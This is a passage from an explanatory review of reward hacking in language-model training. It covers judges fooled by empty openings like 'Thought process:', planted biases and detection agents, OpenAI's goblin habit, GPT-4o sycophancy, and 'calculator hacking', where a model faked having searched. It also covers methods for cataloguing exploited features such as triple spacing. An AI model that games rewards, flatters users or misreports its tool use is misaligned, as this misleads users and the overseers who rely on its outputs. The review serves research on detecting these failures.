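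- News summaries became much shorter when the reward model measured factual consistency.
- The same news summaries contained fewer numbers.

The researchers suggest that ensembles miss such errors because the reward models in them may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, and their agreement then looks like confidence. The models tend to disagree instead on responses near the boundary between good and bad in that data.

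The five features don't all reveal the same kind of error. People hadn't chosen lists more often than they rejected them, so the preference data gives no obvious reason to reward lists, although lists may have accompanied something else that was rewarded. Short news summaries with fewer claims and no numbers are less likely to contradict their sources, so the reward models may have measured factual consistency correctly. The mistake would then be using a reward that ignored how informative a summary was. The policies for each task also started from the same initial policy, which could explain some of the drift they shared.

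*UMM-RM* (2025) describes several later ensemble designs that need less computation or have more varied members, including reward models that share most of their weights and mixtures of specialized networks that handle different prompts. Sharing weights saves computation, but it also seems likely to make members share more errors, since the most varied ensembles did best in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

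### "Thought process:" as a complete answer

A judge that is given the correct answer should be harder to fool. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response. The policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge replied that the answers matched and 0 otherwise.

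During one training run, the responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence shot up. The trained policy was then tested on 5,000 new questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" for 94% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for another 3%. Almost all the rest were similar openings with no solution after them, and the judge still accepted about 90% of the responses.

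In this case the drift was so extreme that nobody had to search for the feature. Zhao and colleagues then tested whether other judges had the same weakness, using ten strings: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the answer to every question in five test sets covering mathematics and general reasoning. None of the strings is an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table gives the false-positive rates for some of the judges, averaged over all strings and test sets, and the highest rate for any single combination of string and test set.

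| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the failed run | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The weakness was widespread, but the most effective string varied by model. Claude 4 Sonnet most often accepted a blank space, and GPT-4o most often accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of the questions in one set of competition problems but accepted a period for none of them. A policy that found the right phrase could therefore exploit General-Verifier despite its low average acceptance rate.

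Averaged over the five test sets, the original judge accepted "Solution" 82% of the time and "Thought process:" 79% of the time, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the policy settled so completely on "Thought process:". The policy may already have begun many answers that way, much as Yan's translation model had already been exposed to hotel reviews. The judge's larger error was to accept almost any opening, and someone who patched only the phrase in the policy's output would have missed that error.

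More such strings are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to the English phrases they already had. GPT-4o accepted one of the texts they found, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer to half of a set of school arithmetic problems.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that it saw only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on the arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. The researchers suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution, rather than the response, with the reference. On general reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't explain all the false positives. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the overall average false-positive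 rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

To fix this problem, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences typically announced a plan without solving anything, so they labeled them all as wrong. They added the sentences to an existing set of 160,000 judged answers and trained two new judges, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. None of the ten test strings appeared in the added sentences. The smaller judge's false-positive rate averaged 0.1% and peaked at 2.9%, while the larger judge's averaged 0.8% and peaked at 5.4%. The smaller judge also agreed with human verdicts on real answers about as well as GPT-4o did.

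Most of that improvement came from training on the original 160,000 answers. An earlier judge, built on the same 7B model and trained on those alone, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The 20,000 new examples removed most of the remaining errors, including where the earlier judge's rate was highest, at 11.5%. They also taught the judge something more general than a list of forbidden phrases, since blank spaces and punctuation look nothing like the sentences in the training data.

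The repaired judges passed a test with fixed strings, but Zhao and colleagues did not report training a new policy against these judges. Such a policy might find a different kind of empty answer, and the researchers leave phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the work, for future study. Bukharin and colleagues ran a more demanding test by attacking each repaired reward model again.

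### Locating a planted bias in the training log

In most training runs, nobody knows which feature to look for or when the policy began to exploit it. Both are known in the experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues that added a bonus for chosen features, so researchers can also use it to test detection methods.

Wang and colleagues trained their policies with rubrics, lists of criteria that an LLM judge uses to score a response. They used two copies of Qwen3.5-27B as judges. One scored the response against the rubric, and the other checked only for the chosen feature and added the bonus of 0.5 if it was present. They trained the policy on the sum but could track the two parts separately. To check the rubric scores, two of the researchers graded a sample of responses by hand. Their grades differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

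In the six runs where the policy exploited the bonus, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score leveled off or fell. The researchers defined the start of exploitation as the first step where the gap between the two had widened and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. In most runs the steps were close together, but for the format bias they ranged from 301 to 443.

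That bias, which favored a rigid three-part structure, also spread unusually slowly. In the other five runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the start. The researchers suspected that the small policy had trouble writing in the required format. When they asked it to use each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with the others. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made exploitation of the format begin at step 262 instead of 316, but the frequency still took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30%. A feature may therefore spread slowly because it is hard to write, so a slow rise is weak evidence of how much the reward model overvalues it.

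Exploitation also hurt performance on a separate test of instruction following. Training without a bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares whole answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that this LLM may share some of the biased judge's preferences. If so, a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the worse policy.

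To detect the planted feature, the researchers built an LLM agent that reads a training log containing prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus or the feature's name. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a feature that might be spreading, counts it at several training steps, and then looks more closely at the period when it became more common. The researchers compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor in which a language model examined samples from 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time.

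The specialized agent detected exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the gradual format run. Claude Code also raised an alarm in every run, but its total error ranged from 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. The simpler monitor missed the exploitation in three runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. A cheerful closing line looks harmless in a single response, so detecting the exploitation requires comparing early responses, where the line is missing, with later ones, where it is usually present. The comparison also has to include the middle of training. In a trial with another model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps and put the start at step 631 instead of 116.

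The agent was better at finding when exploitation began than at naming what the policy exploited. For the run with blessings and friendly closings, it identified the starting point to within seven steps but described the problem as padding with comments about the answer. A version of the agent using a different model described it as excessive length. In the medical run with a bonus for particular words, the agent noticed the phrase "feel free" but labeled the problem as growing length. A developer who acted on those labels might have penalized length and left the real bias in place.

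All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have many, and several features may drift together.

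## Evidence from deployed systems

Unlike Wang and colleagues, who knew which bias they had planted, a company that notices an odd habit in a released model has to trace the cause back through many reward signals and several rounds of training. In April 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of doing this after its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

### Counting goblins

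OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI checked the model's responses for verbal tics because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates, and the increases didn't look alarming at the time.

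GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, used the words even more. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a ChatGPT setting whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so it produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

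If the cause were a general fashion for goblins on the internet, mentions of them would have been spread more evenly. But the clustering alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because a model told to be playful and strange may mention goblins anyway, and OpenAI agrees that the prompt explains part of the habit. The company suspected training because the word had become more common with successive releases.

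### Tracing the habit to a reward

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare responses the model had written during reinforcement learning. The comparison was between responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and responses to the same task that didn't. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

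This is close to measuring the gap in average reward that makes a feature become more common under KL-penalized training. OpenAI estimated the direction of that gap from the policy's own responses, one reward signal at a time, whereas someone who has only the finished model sees the combined effect of all the signals.

The comparison uses responses to the same task, but those responses can differ in more than whether they mention goblins. Suppose the Nerdy reward scored playfulness and ignored vocabulary. Playful answers probably contain more goblins, so responses with goblins would still score higher, like the lists in the earlier example. Replacing the goblin with something duller and leaving the rest of the response unchanged would show whether the reward favored the word itself or the playfulness that accompanies it, but OpenAI reported no such test.

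If the reward responded to playfulness in general, penalizing one word would not stop the policy from overusing another. OpenAI found other overused creatures in later training data, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which suggests that the cause was broader than a single word. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets with a positive gap, and OpenAI did not report how large the gaps were or how many datasets it examined. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If each of 21 independent datasets were equally likely to have a positive or negative gap, 16 or more would be positive about 1.3% of the time. That would be decent evidence if the signal had been chosen in advance, but weaker evidence if it had been picked as the most striking of many. With hundreds of datasets, chance would be a very poor explanation.

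The reward also may not have misjudged any single response. OpenAI concedes that one "little goblin" can be charming, and the Nerdy prompt came close to requesting it. The problem was repetition across many conversations, which a reward model can't detect if it scores each response separately.

### Goblins where the reward did not apply

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but the creatures also appeared in responses written without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions over training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The absolute increases could still have differed greatly. For example, if 10% of Nerdy responses and 0.13% of other responses mentioned goblins, doubling both rates would add 10 percentage points to the first and 0.13 to the second.

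The formula for KL-penalized training doesn't predict this spread. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies under one prompt should leave responses to other prompts unchanged. But a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. Another reward that favored creatures everywhere could have produced the same parallel rise, though the audit singled out only the Nerdy one. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a better test, but OpenAI did not describe one.

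A later laboratory study suggests that such transfer depends on the order of training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on responses that mentioned goblins, keeping the system prompt the same throughout each run. After training under persona prompts, a model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of its responses under the prompt used in training and in 0.4% under others. When they first taught the model the habit with no system prompt and then continued under a persona prompt, the rates were 72.8% under the training persona and 68.0% under others. One persona they tested, the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, kept the habit similarly contained on its own.

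These models imitated examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's model learned from rewards, so the low figure doesn't rule out direct transfer. In the same study, a policy trained with reinforcement learning under a programmer prompt learned to cheat a faulty code grader. It cheated in 49.8% of its responses under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating.

OpenAI describes a second way the habit could spread. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for later supervised training, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. After a model trains on such examples, the frequency of the word no longer reflects the reward alone. If imitation raises a feature from 0.01% of responses to 1%, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance formula becomes about 100 times larger, so the same reward gap makes the feature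 spread about 100 times faster. A researcher who compared training runs from before and after this increase could easily mistake the faster spread for a larger bias in the reward model.

Another problem is that frequencies in live traffic depend on what users ask for. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 dropped. By the figures above, moving every Nerdy user to the other settings would cut goblin mentions by about two-thirds even if the model's weights didn't change. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of such habits, argues that raw frequency isn't enough and considers whether a word is overrepresented against a baseline from the same genre.

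OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored creatures from later training and filtered examples containing the words out of its data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI's account gives no results for a model trained after both changes to training, and such results would not show how much each change had contributed.

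The investigation makes a strong case that the Nerdy reward helped spread the goblins. The symptom was unusually conspicuous, which made the investigation easier. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone can search for a single noun, while a shift in formatting or in how a model frames ambiguous questions would be much harder to notice.

### The agreeable GPT-4o

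On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

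OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account described an update that included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The update also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

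The covariance formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward $r_1$ has weight $1-w$ and the feedback reward $r_2$ has weight $w$. If $g$ measures sycophancy, its initial rate of change is

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_1) + w\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_2).$$

With illustrative covariances of −0.02 for the primary reward and 0.06 for the feedback reward, sycophancy falls when $w$ is 0.2 and rises when it is 0.3, even though both reward models stay the same.

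OpenAI's evidence for this explanation is much weaker than its evidence about the goblins. It called the explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of how each reward scored agreeable and less agreeable responses. It said user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers, which had likely amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Returning to the earlier version undid all the changes at once, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the result which change was responsible.

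The feedback reward may have predicted people's clicks accurately. In that case, the mistake would be treating immediate approval as a measure of quality, since someone can enjoy a flattering answer, press thumbs-up and regret the advice a month later. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

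The tests before release had the same problem. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. But a test based on immediate approval can't reveal that a reward overvalues immediate approval, just as comparing two reward models can't reveal an error they share.

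OpenAI's offline tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were OpenAI's most independent judges, and the company overruled them because the other results were positive. It later called that decision wrong, said it would add tests for sycophancy, and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when the only evidence was qualitative.

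### A web tool for sums

A third habit has been easier to measure than to explain. GPT-5.1 Thinking used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists this among the earlier model's deceptive behaviors as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call it calculator hacking and classify it as reward hacking. Neither document identifies the reward responsible.

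Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured the habit with an LLM grader that could read the model's reasoning. The habit appeared in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. At GPT-5.4's rate, a laboratory test with 500 prompts would probably contain no examples, while the researchers' sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would contain roughly 250.

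Williams and colleagues also tried to make comparisons between models fairer. They take past conversations, remove everything after a user's message, and have a new model write the next response. Two models can then answer the same requests, so changes in what users ask don't affect the comparison. They found that this method would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 launched.

For GPT-5.4, however, the same method predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. The main cause appears to have been differences between the simulated and live environments, which the researchers suspect came from the software they used to generate the responses. A habit that involves a tool can therefore almost disappear in a test that doesn't reproduce the live system closely. For the typical category of misbehavior, live rates also varied more during a single model's use than between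 one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompts.

People outside OpenAI can't repeat most of this work, because they have neither the private conversations nor the model's full reasoning. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Across all the behaviors they tracked, estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. On the behaviors they class as misalignment, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Outsiders can get a rough idea of how common a behavior is, but to repeat the comparison that led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward, they would also need the responses from training and the score each reward gave each response.

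## How the features of exploited outputs are catalogued

The goblin investigation began with a word that a researcher had already noticed. More often, a researcher has thousands of high-scoring responses and no particular suspicion, and must list and name features of the responses before testing any of those features.

### Reading and counting

Most catalogues start with someone reading the outputs, which is how Amrhein and Sennrich found wrong years in translations optimized for COMET. Reading works poorly for rare or inconspicuous features. Someone who reads 100 responses has a 63% chance of seeing at least one example of a feature that occurs in 1% of responses, but will probably see too few to recognize a pattern.

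Counting shows recurrence, provided there is a baseline to compare with. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p_0$ of the reference policy's responses and $p_1$ of the optimized policy's. The odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

This is a better scale than percentage points because it has a direct connection to the reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the weight of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so

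$$\log \mathrm{OR} = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid g=1\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid g=0\big].$$

If the feature adds $b$ points and has no other connection to the score, the right-hand side is $b/\beta$. A rise from 50% to 70% gives an odds ratio of 2.3, and a rise from 0.1% to 1% gives 10.1. At $\beta = 0.5$, those correspond to bonuses of about 0.4 and 1.2 points. Ranking features by percentage points would put the first far ahead, although the reward model may favor the second much more strongly. The calculation can't distinguish a feature that earns points from one that merely accompanies something that does. If the reward model favors long answers, for example, lists would seem to earn points merely because they tend to appear in long answers.

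Odds ratios for rare features are also noisy. In 1,000 responses, 0.1% is a single response, and one more by chance would halve the odds ratio. Someone who compares the frequencies of 10,000 words and accepts every difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time will accept about 500 words by luck. There are two common corrections. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which makes even one false discovery unlikely. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features, so it accepts more features.

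### Patterns that a program can check

Counting single words misses features that aren't single words. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model write small rules instead. They designed the method mainly for text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples, without their labels, in batches of 40 and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, it wrote a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. Such a rule can count bullet points or compare the lengths of two passages.

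GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. A second language model checked whether the results of each pattern's rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty rules. The researchers discarded rules that still failed and merged duplicates, which left 172. They then tested which patterns were associated with particular labels, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and repeated the test on held-out examples. They kept the ten best patterns among those with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both tests.

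A program can check whether a text has a pattern more reliably than a language model can. On ten diagnostic patterns, three language models agreed with a program between 79% and 94% of the time. All three did worst on patterns that combined or negated conditions.

In a test on toxic online comments, the classifier tended to treat mentions of certain groups of people as toxic, and the dataset recorded eight such groups. The ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults, which really are toxic, so they did not reveal this error. UNMASK's ten patterns covered six of the eight groups, missing only men and women. The patterns were more useful than single words with one method of repairing the classifier and less useful with another.

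Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery steps on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, to find patterns that separate its preferred responses from its rejected ones. In the Focus subset, responses of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected, and nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or layout rather than particular words. In the mathematics subset, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with preferred responses, with an odds ratio of 22.7.

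The researchers tested no reward model on these patterns, so the results describe the benchmark, though the researchers describe this as recovering known biases of reward models. In Focus, the direction is the opposite of the usual bias toward length. Some patterns aren't errors, including the strongest one in the safety subset, which was refusing a request for personal information (odds ratio 161).

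In their work on classifiers, they edited each of the ten patterns out of texts and measured how the predictions changed. Nine patterns affected the predictions of BERT, an older language model, and six affected those of the related model RoBERTa. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no reliable effect on either model, although 27 edited pairs were too few to rule out a modest effect.

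### Asking a language model what differs

A rule can't easily check whether a response sounds condescending or contains invented facts. For features like these, a researcher can show a language model two sets of responses and ask how they differ. *VibeCheck*, by Dunlap and colleagues (2024), finds differences in style between language models this way, and the same approach could compare a policy before and after optimization. Wang and colleagues, who found the triple-spacing shortcut, compared high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones and tested each proposed difference.

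1. They wrote 20 topics, such as debugging Python code, interpreting dreams and affirming a conspiracy theory. One language model imagined situations within each topic, and another wrote prompts for each situation.
2. Six open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.
3. For each prompt, a language model looked at several answers with their scores and proposed features that went with the scores. The researchers reversed the scores, so that the model was looking for features of seemingly bad answers. They also didn't mention reward model biases, to discourage it from listing ones it had read about.
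4. Another prompt grouped the roughly 250 proposals by meaning and kept one from each group, leaving 64. The researchers found this more accurate than grouping them by numerical measures of similarity.
5. GPT-5 mini edited each candidate feature into responses, and the reward model scored both versions. The search dropped up to 40% of the candidates, those with the lowest bias strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the trusted judge, then compared the versions for the remaining candidates, and the search dropped up to 30% more, those the judge liked best.
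6. The search kept the 16 best survivors, and a language model wrote four variations on each. Steps 5 and 6 then repeated, for five rounds of testing in all.
7. The researchers tested the final ten candidates for each topic on new prompts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast making edits as well as GPT-5 mini. A candidate passed if the reward model favored it and the judge disfavored it, both with a p-value below 0.05 after Bonferroni correction.

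Step 6 selects the best candidates on two criteria, a high bias strength and a low win rate with the judge. The search first takes every candidate on the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both criteria. It then takes the frontier of the remaining candidates, and repeats this until it has enough.

Triple spacing shows why this matters. The first row below came from a typing error in one sampled response, and each later row is a variation on the one before it.

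| Round | Candidate feature | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized the first two candidates, so a search that kept only favored features would have abandoned this line of search immediately. Doubled words probably survived because the judge never preferred them, and 0% is the best possible rate on that measure. The last two rows show the trade-off, since extra spacing had the higher bias strength but triple spacing had the lower win rate.

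### Seventeen candidates and ten biases

Between zero and five candidates per topic passed validation. The researchers then removed duplicates and features that people might not mind, which left 17 features from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of these passed a stricter test on a third set of prompts, which required the effect to hold for at least two of the three editing models. The table shows the range of results across the three models.

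| Topic of the prompts | Feature | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Explains technical terms in parentheses | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opens by promising analysis without bias | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
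| Political opinions | Puts triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praises vigilance as responsible skepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional in case of distress | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages gathering evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behavior | Adds a checklist for reporting the behavior | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
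| Unethical behavior | Describes mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

Triple spacing is the clearest case of an overvalued feature, because the judge almost never preferred it and the results barely depend on who made the edits. Other features are more debatable. For example, many people would see nothing wrong with suggesting professional help to someone in distress, so the catalogue partly reflects the judge's preferences.

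Seven candidates failed, including ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" The phrase raised the score by about 0.9 points with every editing model, but its win rate with the judge was exactly 50%, so it didn't meet the researchers' definition of a bias. It is still a shortcut, because at $\beta = 0.5$ a bonus of 0.9 would multiply the phrase's odds by about six. A search for features that lower the win rate will miss verbal tics of this kind.

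Other candidates failed because they depended on one model's edits. Writing TikTok ideas as long bullet points had a bias strength of 6.37 when GPT-5 mini made the edits, but 0.27 and 0.99 when the other two models did. GPT-5 mini's edits gave the largest of the three estimates for 12 of the 17 candidates. Since the search used only GPT-5 mini, this looks like another winner's curse, in which the search selected partly for quirks in how that model edits.

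### What repeated rounds add

To see whether the variations were worth the trouble, Wang and colleagues compared five rounds of testing with three rounds and with a single round. Each version tested 320 candidates in total for each topic. To score a set of biases, they sorted them from the highest bias strength to the lowest and computed

$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\Big),$$

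where $R(A_i)$ is the bias strength of feature $A_i$ and $\langle e_i, e_j\rangle$ measures how similar two descriptions are, with 1 meaning identical. A near copy of a stronger bias therefore adds almost nothing. If two biases have strengths of 2 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.9, the total is 2.15 instead of 3.5.

Five rounds did best overall, followed by three rounds and then one. However, the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced biases to compare, so the ranking is tentative.

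A second experiment gives a reason to expect an advantage. The researchers planted biases toward three features that a program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They made two altered copies of one reward model's scores, adding a bonus for the feature in one and subtracting it in the other. The first copy served as the reward model and the second as the judge. They added random noise to both and checked whether the proposal step suggested the planted feature.

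The step succeeded most often when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many didn't. It rarely suggested a feature that almost none of them had. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, but the pattern makes sense, since a language model that compares responses can't identify a feature that none of them has. Writing variations is one way to find such features. None of the sampled responses used triple spacing or included a reporting checklist, yet both were among the ten biases.

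The step also did badly when nearly every response had the feature. Heavy optimization usually has this result, and a list or stock phrase may appear in almost every output. To find the most successful shortcuts, a researcher would then need to compare the optimized outputs with responses from the reference policy, not only with one another.

Even at noise levels that almost hid the planted bonus, the proposal step often suggested affirmative openings. The language model was apparently proposing a familiar feature without relying much on the scores. It wouldn't have that advantage with an unfamiliar feature, so success with "Sure" is weak evidence of how often the method would find something as odd as triple spacing.

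### Training a model to explain scores

Wang and colleagues tested proposals that a language model had already made. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the results of such tests to train the model that makes the proposals. This model, the explainer, reads a prompt and two responses and lists features that might account for the difference in their scores.

For each proposed feature, a second language model makes two edits. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower that response's score. A feature passes if both scores change as expected. In one example, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two answers to the equation $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$. Both were wrong, since $v$ is −1. The higher-scoring answer worked through numbered steps to reach 24, and the lower-scoring one just gave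 4. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the short answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing it from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

He and Wu's team first trained small language models to imitate explanations from GPT-4o. They then collected explanations of 4,000 pairs, tested them, and trained the models further to favor explanations that passed both tests over ones that didn't. The table shows how many explanations of 300 new pairs passed both tests. The ranges cover the different explainers they trained.

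| Target reward model | GPT-4o | After imitation | After training on test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |

The feedback helped every time, but more than half of the explanations still failed. Some that passed are probably wrong too, because if an edit moved the score up or down at random, an explanation would pass each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time.

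To find biases, He and colleagues explained 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 condensed what was left into six suspected biases:

- padding an answer with little new content
- using polished or technical language
- restating the user's situation
- broadening the answer beyond the question
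- using more decisive wording
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

Because the filter required disagreement with people, the six biases rest on fewer than 50 pairs, unless the reward model was wrong every time.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on examples in which the worse response contained one of the biases found for that model. On a benchmark of responses that exploit reward models, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8% for FsfairX, from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral and from 76.9% to 78.0% for Skywork. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 74.8%, 76.2% and 77.6% respectively. Identifying the biases therefore helped, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of each improvement.

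### How names go wrong

A feature can pass every test and still have a misleading name, as the bias toward quoting officials shows. Wang and colleagues suspected that this bias was a special case, so they wrote a broader description covering any invented but plausible details about a fictitious event. Its bias strength was 2.52, about twice that of the quotations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of that size implies that people would choose the invented details 93% of the time, but the judge chose them 16% of the time. Training the reward model to stop overvaluing quotations might have left most of the problem in place.

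Several of the other biases may also share a cause. The researchers published randomly chosen edits for five of the features. For three of them (the quotations, the mistakes that get people caught and the mental health advice), eight of the nine original responses were short refusals, such as "I can't help with that," or admissions that the model couldn't check something. The reward model might favor almost any addition to a bare refusal. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same refusals would help settle whether it does.

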